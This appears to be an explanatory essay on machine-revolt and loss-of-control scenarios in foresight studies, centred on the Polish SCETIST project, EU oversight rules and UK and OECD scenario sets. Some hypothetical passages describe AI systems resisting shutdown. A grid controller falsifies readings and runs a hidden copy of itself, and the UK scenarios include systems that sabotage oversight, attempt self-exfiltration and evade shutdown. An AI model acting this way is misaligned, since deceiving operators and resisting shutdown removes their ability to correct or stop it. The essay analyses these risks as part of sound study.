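# Could autonomous decision systems escape human oversight? The machine-revolt scenario in foresight studies

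## What is a machine revolt, and what is a foresight study?

In studies of the future, a machine revolt is a scenario in which automated systems act against the people responsible for supervising them, and those people cannot regain control. Satirists and playwrights wrote about the idea before computers existed, mathematicians took it up in the middle of the twentieth century, and governments now assess a version of it called loss of control. The scenario involves autonomous decision systems, which choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include software that trades shares and AI agents that buy things and write code on a user's behalf.

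### What a foresight study does

A foresight study is an organised exercise in which people, usually experts, work out several possible futures to help a government or company make better decisions in the present. They do not claim that any of these futures will happen. A forecaster, by contrast, might say there is a 20% chance of a nationwide blackout in France before 2030. In 2030 anyone can check whether it happened, and across many such forecasts one can check whether events given a 20% chance happened about a fifth of the time. A foresight study cannot be scored this way, because it describes several mutually exclusive futures and need not give a probability for any of them.

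Grout (2018), in *The Singularity Isn't Simple! (However We Look at It)*, separates the accuracy of a prediction from its justification, meaning a coherent argument for it. Readers can assess only the justification in advance. Grout also separates predictions that failed to come true from developments that nobody foresaw, which he finds the harder problem. In Michael Moorcock's 1970s novels, set millions of years in the future, people can create life and cheat death, but they have to fly to the far side of the planet to find out what is happening there, because Moorcock had not imagined anything like the internet. Technologies also develop together and change one another, so an error about one leads to errors about the rest. This is a decent argument for preparing several futures instead of relying on a single best guess. It also means that the inclusion of a machine revolt in a foresight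 study doesn't show that the study rates it as likely.

The basic product of a foresight study is a scenario, an internally consistent account of one possible future and the steps that lead to it. In the early 1970s, before the 1973 oil shock, planners at Shell wrote a scenario in which exporting countries held back oil and the price jumped, and they worked out why those governments would find this in their interest.

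Many foresight studies collect expert opinion through a Delphi survey, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see how the group answered, and may revise their answers in a further round. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer ran an early one at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and in 1964 published the dates by which their panels expected developments such as automatic translation. Anonymity keeps well-known experts from swaying the others, but the panel may still agree on a wrong answer.

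A wild card is an event that people consider unlikely but that would have very large effects, such as a solar storm that destroys transformers across a continent. A tabletop exercise is a staged crisis in which participants play the decision-makers while the organisers record their choices. In GridEx, which the North American Electric Reliability Corporation holds every two years, utility executives and officials talk through an attack on the power grid. Such exercises provide evidence about what people would do in a crisis, but almost none about whether it will happen. Foresight studies freely combine these tools, and some, including the Polish project SCETIST, have produced scenarios in which machines dominate.

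### From Butler's letter to the badly specified goal

Accounts of machine revolt usually start with *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter that Samuel Butler published under the name "Cellarius" in The Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. Butler treated machinery as a new kingdom of life and argued that people were breeding their own successors by giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves. His machines know "no jealousy, no avarice", and he expected them to treat people about as kindly as people treat horses and dogs, since they would still need humans to feed and repair them. Butler calls only on humans to fight, urging them to declare "war to the death" on every machine, and adds that if this has become impossible, their servitude has already begun. Osborne, in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, notes that Butler worked the letter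 into his novel *Erewhon* (1872). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the machines never take control in the novel either.

Revolt entered the tradition later, with Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which also introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. In the play, a company manufactures artificial workers out of synthetic flesh. After one of its scientists makes some of them more human, the workers come to resent their service, organise, and kill every person but one. Their motive is that of an oppressed class. This works very well as drama, but it makes the danger depend entirely on machines having grievances, so a reader who doubts that they can may reasonably stop worrying.

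Norbert Wiener was the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the reassuring belief of his day that people can always step in and change a machine's course because nothing comes out of it that they have not put in. He cited the checkers programs of the time, which learned from their own games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play, using strategies the programmers could not foresee even though they had written every line of the code.

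He then made two arguments that have lasted. The first is that people may be able in principle to understand everything a machine does, but understand it too late to act, as a driver may see a wall and fail to brake in time. The power to stop a machine is of little use to people who don't know when to stop it. Wiener compared their position to locomotor ataxia, a disease in which the muscles work but the patient falls because he gets no signal of where his limbs are.

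His other argument is that a machine with the wrong goal can do harm without any hostility, and that its competence makes the outcome worse. If engineers train a machine for war on a war game whose rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output can bankrupt its owner by making bottles he can't sell. In the fable, the sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to fetch water and nearly drowns because the broom does exactly what he told it.

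I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing during the war, added a mechanism in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularized the idea in a 1993 essay on the "technological singularity". He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era soon afterwards.

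Grout complains that discussions of the singularity mix definitions that set out which developments would produce it with definitions that only describe what the world would look like afterwards. The same complaint applies to many stories of machine revolt. A foresight scenario has to set out, step by step, the developments that would lead to the outcome.

Wiener's problem is now called misalignment, a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those its developers or users intended. Misalignment alone can explain a system that runs out of control, like the apprentice's broom. Explaining why a system would also hide from its overseers takes a further argument based on instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any final goal, such as staying in operation.

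### What people would lose

Human oversight is people's practical ability to understand, correct, override and stop a system. The EU's AI Act regulates most heavily the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires developers to build these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. They must be free to disregard, override or reverse any output, and able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state.

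The article gives "correct" the least attention of the four parts. It gives the overseer power over single outputs and the power to shut the system down, but includes little about changing the system's goals. The EU's separate Code of Practice for general-purpose models comes closer to covering this. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) quotes the Code's definition of loss of control, which refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

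Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed it. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

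Loss of control is the state in which oversight has failed and people have no evident way to restore it. The most widely cited definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It describes a scenario in which at least one general-purpose AI system ends up beyond the control of any person or institution, with "no clear path to regaining control". In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, regaining control is instead "either extremely costly or impossible". The newer wording covers a case that the older one arguably leaves out, in which people know how to regain control but doing so would be ruinous. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) keeps the older wording.

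Neither wording is settled. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) looked for a common, clear definition in the AI literature and in other safety-critical industries and found none. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control comes in degrees and exists at several scales, starting with individuals' control over their own lives. It proposes watching what humans can no longer do, regardless of what machines can do. That seems right for the process leading to a loss of control, but the Safety Reports' definitions fit the outcome better.

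### The active and the passive form

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also gives the fullest account of the distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by obscuring what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or trust the systems so much that they stop checking them. Competition encourages such delegation, since a company or government that delegates less may fall behind.

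A revolt scenario is the active form, and the passive form can be more plainly called gradual dependence. Neither implies consciousness or hatred. Both Safety Reports define the relevant capabilities, including deception, only by a system's outputs and their effects. Wiener's argument about goals underlies most accounts of the active form, and his argument about speed relates to the passive form.

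The active form can be intended, when somebody designs or instructs the system to escape control, or unintended. Most research concerns the unintended kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) narrows the scope further to systems that seek power, on the ground that a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. The 2026 Safety Report's chapter on loss of control also covers only the active form, and the report discusses the passive form in a footnote and part of a chapter on human autonomy. It therefore helps to check which form recent work means by "loss of control".

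### One power grid, two failures

Suppose the operator of a national power grid installs an AI controller. Every few seconds, the controller matches supply to demand by raising or lowering the output of power stations, drawing on batteries and, in an emergency, cutting off districts. Its goal is to minimize customer-hours without power. To oversee it, engineers in the control room can watch a display, change the controller's settings through a menu, override individual orders, and use a switch to return the grid to manual operation.

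In the active version, the problem starts in training, where the controller learned from simulations in which manual operation usually meant more hours without power, because people are slower. Along with useful behavior, it picked up a tendency to prevent whatever leads engineers to throw the switch. It displays a smaller reserve than the grid has, so that a switchover looks dangerous, and starts a second copy of itself on a backup server. When the engineers finally notice the false readings and throw the switch, the copy keeps sending commands, and crews have to drive from substation to substation to disconnect equipment by hand.

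This story could happen without malice, but only under certain conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three: capabilities sufficient to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment environment that gives the opportunity. For the environment, the report considers how critical the setting is (energy grids are one of its examples), what channels the system can reach, and what it has permission to do. If the operator had let the controller only print advice on a screen, the false readings might still have appeared, but no copy could have opened a breaker.

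In the passive version the controller works as its makers intended. For the first year engineers must approve each order, and they reject almost none. The operator then asks them to review only the exceptions, and later drops the night shift to cut costs. Meanwhile the grid takes on millions of rooftop panels and home batteries, which it can absorb only because the controller balances them faster than any person could. The engineers who knew how to run the system by hand retire. After fifteen years the switch still works, but throwing it would black out the country. An investigator would find the evidence in staffing plans and the dates of the last manual drills, rather than in the false readings and hidden copies of the first failure.

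Whether Article 14 would cover this controller depends largely on how its provider describes it. The Act treats AI in the electricity supply as high-risk when it serves as a safety component, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July, specifies that a system intended solely for such things as performance optimisation or automation has no safety function. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which refers to guidelines still in draft, counts anomaly-detection software as high-risk if it supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown, but not if it only flags anomalies for an operator to check. That distinction may be hard to draw in a control room. Forecasts of grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals are not high-risk either, although the Commission acknowledges that a faulty one could affect grid stability.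 An operator could therefore gradually hand over much of its judgement to forecasting tools without the oversight rule ever applying.

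## How did a Polish foresight project come to a scenario in which machines dominate?

SCETIST was mainly a study of the software market. Its full title was "Scenarios and Development Trends of Selected Information Society Technologies until 2025", and three Polish institutions ran it from 2010 to 2013: the Progress & Business Foundation in Kraków, the Jagiellonian University, and a computer science institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences in Gliwice. Andrzej Skulimowski, an automation researcher at AGH University in Kraków, led the project. Many Polish institutions carried out foresight projects in those years, most with support from publicly funded programmes, to work out which technologies parts of the economy should invest in.

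*Perspektywy rozwoju wybranych technologii społeczeństwa informacyjnego do roku 2025* (Skulimowski, 2018), a summary for Polish readers, sorts the project's scenarios into four groups: everyday applications such as e-learning and mobile health services; business software; quantum computing; and a group that covers vision systems, links between brains and computers, and autonomous decision systems. The scenario in which machines dominate belongs to the last group. It is a small part of a project that also modelled the number of smartphones per 100 Poles and the balance of IT specialists moving into and out of the country.

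### How the survey worked

Much of the raw material came from a Delphi survey with rounds in 2012 and 2013 and an update round with the same participants after the project ended. The second round had 211 questions: 18 on general trends, 166 on expert systems, decision support and related technologies, and 27 on quantum computing. Between rounds, the experts saw their own earlier replies next to the group's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 Delphi studies on the future of AI from 2014 to 2024, all later than SCETIST's main rounds.

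The experts could skip whatever lay outside their competence. Skulimowski (2021), in *Visions of a Future Research Workplace Arising from Recent Foresight Exercises*, reports that of more than 100 respondents only 43 to 48 answered the questions on the future of expert systems, which are the ones that matter here. (A recent Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drew on 272 experts.)

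Some replies counted more than others. Respondents rated how certain they were, on a scale that the analysts converted to numbers from 0 ("I don't know") to 1 ("complete certainty"), and rated the credibility of their individual replies. The survey software added a competence score based on each person's publications, research projects and earlier participation in surveys. For example, if one expert answers 20% with full weight and two others answer 40% and 60% with half weight, the weighted mean is 35%, compared with an unweighted mean of 40%.

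For most questions the weights made no significant difference. Skulimowski concludes that the experts were about equally able to forecast. It could also mean that the weights failed to measure forecasting ability, since publications and projects are not a record of accurate forecasts. He then chose whichever version, weighted or unweighted, had the smaller statistical error, measured by the standard deviation. This rule is slightly worrying because it favours the version in which the experts seem to agree more.

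To test for consensus, the analysts looked at how widely the middle of the group was spread. The interquartile range (IQR) is the width of the band that holds the middle half of the answers, and the interquintile range (IQVR) is the width of the band that holds the middle three fifths. They divided each by R, the distance between the highest and lowest answers after removing outliers, and counted the result as consensus if it fell below a threshold:

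IQR / R ≤ η₁ and/or IQVR / R ≤ η₂, with η₁ ≤ η₂

If the answers to a question run from 10% to 90%, with the middle half spanning 25 points and the middle three fifths spanning 35, the ratios of these spans to the full range are 0.31 and 0.44. Whether this counts as a consensus depends on thresholds that the 2021 chapter does not give.

The analysts also tested whether the distribution of answers had one peak or several. Several peaks would have meant that the experts had split into camps, and the project could have built a separate scenario on each camp's view.

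### Global expert systems and question 11.9

The questions on expert systems concern global expert systems, a technology that did not exist and that Skulimowski had named himself. An expert system is a program that applies stored specialist knowledge to a user's problem. In *Universal Intelligence, Creativity, and Trust in Emerging Global Expert Systems*, Skulimowski (2013) defined a global expert system as a network of "all knowledge sources, sensors, databases, repositories, and processing units", human or artificial, that can together answer questions as an expert system does. People are therefore part of the system as well as its users.

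A query spreads through the network from one unit to the next. Suppose a doctor asks whether two drugs are safe together. The hospital database has information on only one of them, so it rewrites the query to cover only the other and passes it to a chemical repository, which may in turn query a pharmacologist. Each unit combines what it receives with the information it already has and sends the result back the way the query came. When the answer is complete, all the units switch off. The system chooses the order in which it contacts them to get the most information in the least time and at the lowest cost.

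Every source has a trust coefficient between 0 and 1, and the trust in the final answer can be higher than the trust in any single source. Agreement between independent sources can justify this. If two independent sources are each right 80% of the time and give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is right about 94% of the time, assuming yes and no were equally likely beforehand.

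In question 11.9, respondents estimated what share of problems and queries such systems would solve better than human experts. Forty-six people answered for 2015 and 45 for each later year. The table shows their answers in per cent. The last column, which is not from the project, gives the year in which a simple growth curve fitted to each row reaches 50%.

| Answers to question 11.9 | 2015 | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 | Curve reaches 50% |
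|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 14.5 | 23.1 | 31.7 | 45.8 | 2032 |
| Weighted median | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 2033 |
| Top of the lowest fifth | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 2038 |
| Bottom of the highest fifth | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 2027 |

The answers formed a single cluster at all four dates. Their interquartile range widened from 15 points for 2015 to 25 points for 2030, but the mean rose much faster. Skulimowski interprets this kind of pattern as a shared expectation that something will happen, with considerable uncertainty about when.

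The question doesn't specify which problems the percentage is based on. If every query counts once, machines could pass 50% by handling routine questions, as calculators long ago took over most arithmetic, while experts remained better at everything difficult. The accompanying text adds to the confusion by saying that the question is about previously intractable problems. Without a defined set of problems, nobody can now say whether the forecast of 31.7% for 2025 was right.

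### The year 2037

Skulimowski fits a logistic curve to these answers and calculates that in 2037 global expert systems will solve most problems better than experts. People often use this S-shaped curve to model the spread of a technology, which starts slowly, speeds up, and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. He calls 2037 "a kind of a singularity", though only in a limited sense.

Anyone can redo this with the published means. The simplest logistic curve has a ceiling of 100% and two unknowns, a growth rate k and the year t₀ in which it passes 50%:

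p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Taking the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), turns the curve into a straight line. The four means become −1.78, −1.20, −0.77 and −0.17. The best-fitting line through them rises by about 0.105 a year and crosses zero, which corresponds to 50%, late in 2031. The plain curve therefore reaches 50% in roughly 2032, five years before the published date, and 63% by 2037. Even a straight line through the original percentages crosses 50% in about 2033.

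Lowering the ceiling delays the crossing, but in this calculation the ceiling has to fall to about 53% to delay it until 2037. It is hard to see why machines would come to beat experts on just over half of all problems and then stop there. Skulimowski may have weighted the data differently, or fitted something other than the means. The chapter doesn't give the parameters or the ceiling, so a reader can't tell.

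This doesn't make 2032 the right answer. Both dates lie beyond 2030, the last year the survey asked about, and the choice between them comes from the curve, not from anything an expert said. Disagreement among the experts matters even more. The last two rows of the table give 2038 for the cautious end of the group and 2027 for the confident end, so the dates span about a decade even without the most extreme fifth on either side. A fair summary of the evidence would be "some time between the late 2020s and the late 2030s, if the question means anything definite", which is much less precise than a single year. Skulimowski also writes elsewhere in the chapter that these systems should outperform experts at complex tasks within a time frame similar to 2030, which fits badly with his own date.

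### Three scenarios and one condition

The experts did not split into camps on question 11.9 or on any of the other four questions in the chapter. The answers to each question formed a single cluster, so they don't explain where the project got a good future and a bad one.

The way SCETIST built its scenarios is part of the explanation. The project relied partly on a computer model of the information society. *The Role of Creativity in the Development of Future Intelligent Decision Technologies* (Skulimowski, 2016) describes this model as a hybrid, in which some parts recalculate at regular intervals and others change when an event occurs. Experts then discussed and refined the output. According to the Skulimowski summary of 2018, the analysts started from a large number of elementary scenarios, each a possible sequence of future decisions. They kept only sequences that were rational and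 Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative did better on one goal without doing worse on another. They then used k-means clustering to group the remaining sequences into a few main scenarios.

K-means produces as many groups as the analyst specifies, even if the data don't naturally fall into that many. SCETIST chose three, so that scenarios for different technologies would look alike, and named the groups neutral, optimistic and pessimistic. A pessimistic scenario for autonomous systems was therefore almost bound to appear, as one did for the other technologies. We learn very little from the fact that it exists, and its content is more interesting.

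In the optimistic scenario, autonomous decision systems gain more and more power, but people keep pace. Supervisors control the systems directly through brain–computer interfaces, which read signals from the brain or send signals to it. The same interfaces connect people to global expert systems, so they can draw on the world's knowledge quickly enough to keep making decisions as good as the machines'.

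In the pessimistic scenario, the technologies behind autonomous systems develop faster than the interfaces and expert systems. Research problems become too complex and the data too plentiful for people to handle, so autonomous systems take over a growing share of creative work. As Skulimowski describes it, these systems eventually specify the goals, criteria, constraints and target quality, as well as where a solution applies, while human researchers assist them.

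In the neutral scenario, technology slows down after various setbacks, which postpones the competition between people and machines until after 2030. The project's convention was to call the main or most probable scenario neutral, but for autonomous systems SCETIST ranked the slowdown as the least probable of the three.

One condition separates the first two futures: whether brain–computer interfaces become good enough to connect people directly to global expert systems and support their creative work. Skulimowski writes that the survey results in his chapter support the optimistic scenario because they suggest that expert systems combined with such interfaces will ensure control over advanced AI. But none of the five questions he presents is about interfaces or control. They cover what share of researchers consider online information fully representative of their field, how much online quantitative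 information is verified, how much of the Web's information expert software could process, how many queries people will try to answer online, and how often machines will beat experts. SCETIST did survey experts separately about brain–computer interfaces, and Skulimowski reports those results in other papers, but a forecast that an interface will exist does not imply that it will keep anyone in control.

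None of this describes a revolt, and neither the 2021 chapter nor the 2018 Polish summary uses the word or its Polish equivalent, *bunt*. SCETIST wrote of autonomous systems that "can dominate", and the chapter notes that people often call the pessimistic scenario "the AI threat problem". The project's explanation was that people lose control because the systems grow too sophisticated for them to analyse. No system in these accounts hides anything, copies itself or resists a shutdown. This is passive loss of control in the terms of the International AI Safety Reports, and readers who cite SCETIST as a forecast of machine revolt are reading the active form into it.

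### From outperforming experts to escaping control

Even if the experts were right and machines solved most problems better than specialists by the 2030s, that alone would not mean people had lost control of them. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but anyone can still close a chess program in the middle of a game.

Superior performance weakens oversight in one respect, because a supervisor who could not have found the answer may also be unable to judge it. How serious this is depends on the problem, since checking is often much easier than solving. A mathematician can follow a proof that she would never have discovered, and an engineer can load-test a bridge component that software designed. A thirty-year plan for a pension system can't be tested this way, so the supervisor has to trust the machine or do without it. Question 11.9 does not distinguish between these kinds of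 problem. The second kind is where being outperformed threatens people's ability to understand and correct a system, though their ability to stop it depends on other things.

Whether a system could escape oversight depends partly on what it has permission to do. The design of global expert systems reveals more about this than the survey does. Skulimowski suggests giving autonomous web crawlers automatic subscription passwords and the means to make small payments, so that they can reach paid or sensitive sources without asking anyone. That would worry an auditor even if the crawlers were no more intelligent than a person. However, the design also has a useful safeguard, since it switches every unit off once it has delivered its information. To escape, units would have to stay active after their task was over, and being good at solving problems does not make them do so.

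In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the three conditions for active loss of control are sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them, and an environment that offers the opportunity. A system that beats experts may partly meet the first condition, but it might still lack the skills that escape requires, such as concealing its activity or breaking into other computers. The survey did not cover those skills or the other two conditions.

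The inference from "outperforms experts" to "dominates" is stronger, because people may themselves choose to defer to the machine. Once a machine's answers are usually better, overruling it usually makes things worse, and those who overrule it will have to explain themselves. Skulimowski notes that users may reject a useful answer because nobody can explain where it came from. They lose the answer, but may prefer that to breaking security rules. If they lose enough by refusing such answers, they may start accepting them.

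In the pessimistic scenario, machines choose goals as well as methods because of complexity and the volume of data. Those are good reasons to delegate methods, but they don't explain why people would also hand over goals. The director of a medical laboratory might let software decide which of 10,000 compounds to test against malaria without letting it decide whether to work on malaria. She could lose control of the goal if, for instance, the software also ranked diseases by the prospect of success and she approved the ranking every year because she couldn't assess it. This is quite plausible, but it depends on funding and habit, and SCETIST's survey has no evidence on either.

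### Brain–computer interfaces as a safeguard

Others have also considered the project's remedy. Science in Poland's interview *Will Artificial Intelligence lead to a better life* brings up Elon Musk's argument that people should connect themselves to AI with implanted chips so that superintelligent computers do not outmatch them. The interviewee replies that people are already connected to computers every day in a way, only through a very slow interface. Al-Imam also thinks that integrating AI with humans through interfaces "can be protective", but regards legislation as mandatory as well.

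The case for this safeguard depends on loss of control being a problem of speed. Wiener's driver hits the wall because he understands too late, so a faster connection between the road and his brain might save him. Speed may be the problem for some systems, but a screen can already show people far more than they can think about, and an engineer who can't follow a controller's reasoning on a display won't necessarily follow it through a headset. When comprehension is the bottleneck, a better explanation would help more than a faster connection. Skulimowski's chapter mentions explainable AI, a set of methods for presenting a system's results in a form people can understand, which require no link to the brain.

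A two-way interface also gives the system a way to influence its supervisor. In the previous section's grid example, a controller showed engineers false readings on a display, but they could in principle have checked a meter themselves. If the controller could stimulate their brains directly, such an independent check might be harder to make. An interface that helps people control a trustworthy system could make an untrustworthy one more dangerous, even though the safeguard is meant for untrustworthy systems.

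By 2026, the project's assumptions about AI have held up better than those about interfaces. One survey question concerned a successor to Wolfram Alpha, a website that computes answers to factual questions. The successor would give an informed reply to virtually any query, and experts estimated how much of the information on the Web it would be able to use. The median answer for 2015 was zero, which meant that the respondent did not believe in such software. The average estimates were 14.5% by 2025 and 26.9% by 2030. There is no agreed way to measure these percentages, but software that attempts a reply to almost any question has been in wide public use since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This software is built on neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text, whereas SCETIST envisaged a worldwide network of databases passing queries to one another.

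Some of the survey's other forecasts are easier to check. The experts expected the Web to hold 1.6 zettabytes of information in 2020 (a zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes), and Skulimowski finds this close to a figure of 2 zettabytes for 2019. But his footnote leads to statistics on consumer internet traffic, which measure how much data people send and receive, not how much the Web holds. The same experts thought that people with internet access would take 72% of their questions online by 2030, while a later survey for the EU project MOVING put this above 90%. Although this only compares one forecast with another, it suggests that the earlier panel was too cautious about ordinary use of the Web.

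The project's forecasts about interfaces have held up poorly. The Skulimowski summary expected computers in glasses and wristbands, including some with brain–computer interfaces, to become common around 2025. Smart glasses and watches have spread, but people control them by voice, touch and movement. The most impressive brain–computer interfaces are implants for people with paralysis. In 2023 a team at Stanford University decoded a patient's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of normal conversation, and got about one word in four wrong with a large vocabulary. A year later a team at the University of California, Davis, reported about 97% accuracy at roughly 32 words a minute. These results are valuable for people who can't speak, but a healthy supervisor can already talk faster than either system decodes speech.

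Moreover, they only carry information out of the brain. SCETIST's optimistic scenario also requires information to flow in, and Skulimowski places the greatest hope in devices that require no surgery. His chapter cites two experiments on direct communication between brains. In the 2014 experiment, Grau and colleagues sent simple greetings from a person in India to people in France at around two bits a minute, using magnetic pulses to make the recipients see flashes of light that encoded the message. In the 2019 experiment, Jiang and colleagues had two people tell a third whether to rotate a falling block in a game similar to Tetris, one bit at a time. No publicly known device comes anywhere near giving a person the contents of a research database this way.

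Taken literally, the project's condition therefore puts the world of 2026 on the pessimistic branch, because autonomous systems are well ahead of the interfaces that were supposed to keep people in charge. I don't think that is a good reason to conclude that machines are about to dominate. The condition assumes a race between global expert systems, which help people, and autonomous decision systems, which compete against them. But the same general-purpose models now do both jobs, since a model that answers a researcher's questions can also run as an agent. Improving the model advances both technologies, so it no longer makes sense to ask which is ahead. This also affects question 11.9, because the date when expert systems overtake experts was supposed to measure the progress of the technology that helps people.

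SCETIST recommended that Poland support research on brain–computer interfaces, and described autonomous decision systems as an opportunity for Polish companies. It expected that combining the two might determine how competitive advanced robots would be by 2025. Autonomous systems have since spread without the interfaces. In 2026, people control them by restricting their permissions, monitoring and testing them, and keeping the ability to switch them off. The project's condition includes none of these measures.

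## How do other exercises build scenarios of lost control?

SCETIST treated machine dominance as a side issue, but more recent exercises have treated loss of control as a subject in its own right. Some combine uncertain factors into a set of contrasting futures. Others tell one story in detail, stage the crisis as a game, or collect scenarios that other people have written. These methods are used to answer different questions, and some are much more likely than others to include a machine revolt.

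### Futures built from uncertain factors

In Britain, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives departments five futures to test their policies against. The office worked on them with the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and did not estimate how likely any of them is. It started from a set of scenarios it had made in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts, and the procedure it used then explains much of the new edition's content.

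The 2023 team picked five factors that seemed both important and uncertain: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that contained incompatible outcomes, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

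The Government Office for Science prepared its 2023 scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit that November. Half of the 32 combinations of factors include the unsafe outcome. Five combinations drawn at random would all lack it only about 2% of the time, and experts who vote for variety are even less likely to leave it out. As with SCETIST's pessimistic group, an unsafe future was almost certain to appear once the team had chosen its factors. The office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which presents the 2023 set, also explains that the office deliberately left out largely benign futures.

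The 2026 edition adds a more favourable future, Augmented Growth. All five futures still assume that the British government does nothing in response, so that officials can add their own policy and see what changes. This assumption may make oversight look more fragile than it would be, although British policy might make little difference to a system built in the United States.

The team has separated job losses from adoption, so there are now six factors, each scored from 1 to 5. A score of 1 for "security", previously called safety, means that AI systems often act in unintended ways and evade human control, and that people also misuse them on a large scale. A score of 5 means that systems do what their operators intend and misuse is rarer. A low score can therefore reflect loss of control or human misuse, and only the accompanying story makes clear which.

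The Take-Off scenario scores 1. AI systems automate AI research, and from 2029 the best of them outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. During training, the leading system acquires goals that include resisting human control, and its operators don't notice. The United States is in an arms race with China, so people dismiss the safety concerns and give the system control of critical infrastructure. The system covertly sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each fix appears to work. People still sign off on major decisions, but they almost always approve recommendations they struggle to understand. The Government Office for Science points out that this gives the system more room to pursue its own goals, so the revolt depends partly on people having stopped checking.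 The story ends before any catastrophe, and a short outlook to 2040 mentions attacks on infrastructure and a threat to human existence only as possibilities.

Open Frontier also has rogue systems, which is more surprising because the scenario has the lowest capability score, 1. AI progress slows after 2028, but powerful models with open weights spread widely. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run and alter it. Operators occasionally lose control through misalignment, sabotage or chains of failures among many agents. The rogue systems then coordinate vast numbers of copies, gather resources and evade shutdown. Unlike I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, this scenario doesn't require a machine that surpasses people at everything. However, its systems still need intermittent human help, and the scenario doesn't explain how the rogue ones escape for long without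 it.

In Transformation Economy, the systems generally behave as intended and security scores a 4. People oversee teams of agents but override them "less and less", and they gradually lose influence over decisions. The security score doesn't reflect this gradual dependence, so a department that looked only at the scores would conclude that people still had good control of the systems.

The OECD published a set of scenarios that varies much less. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four paths on which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score each path on nine abilities, from language to robotics, where a score of 5 is roughly human level. They assign no probabilities and conclude that the evidence rules out none of the four.

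To make the paths concrete, the paper extrapolates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate. For software tasks, that length had been doubling about every seven months. The steady path keeps this pace. On the slow path each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and on the fast path each takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes seven months, starting in October 2025, where the paper's evidence ends, the steady path reaches about eight doublings by mid-2030, which multiplies task length by roughly 280. The slow path reaches fewer than five, for a factor of roughly 26, and the fast path about sixteen, for a factor in the tens of thousands.

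On the fast path, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67 and so on), so the total never exceeds 7 / 0.1 = 70 months, however many doublings there are. The formula therefore gives an infinitely long task in 2031, which the paper avoids by stopping a year earlier. The infinite result isn't credible, but it shows how much an exercise can depend on its end date.

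On this fast path, AI systems match people at most or all cognitive work and pursue broad strategic goals that they can revise themselves. The paper also includes a variant with superintelligence. Neither description covers whether anyone could stop such a system. The OECD's nine interviewees included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists who warn about loss of control, so the choice of experts doesn't explain the omission. The eight questions the team asked them were all about what AI would be able to do and how much human help it would need.

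In the comparison with Take-Off, both teams start from almost the same machine and describe its robots in the same words. The British team also asked whether the machine would remain under control, and only its version contains a revolt.

### One story with two endings

AI 2027 favors detail over breadth. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the scenario in order, a few months of events at a time, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They say they weren't aiming for any particular outcome. They finished a catastrophic ending first, then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

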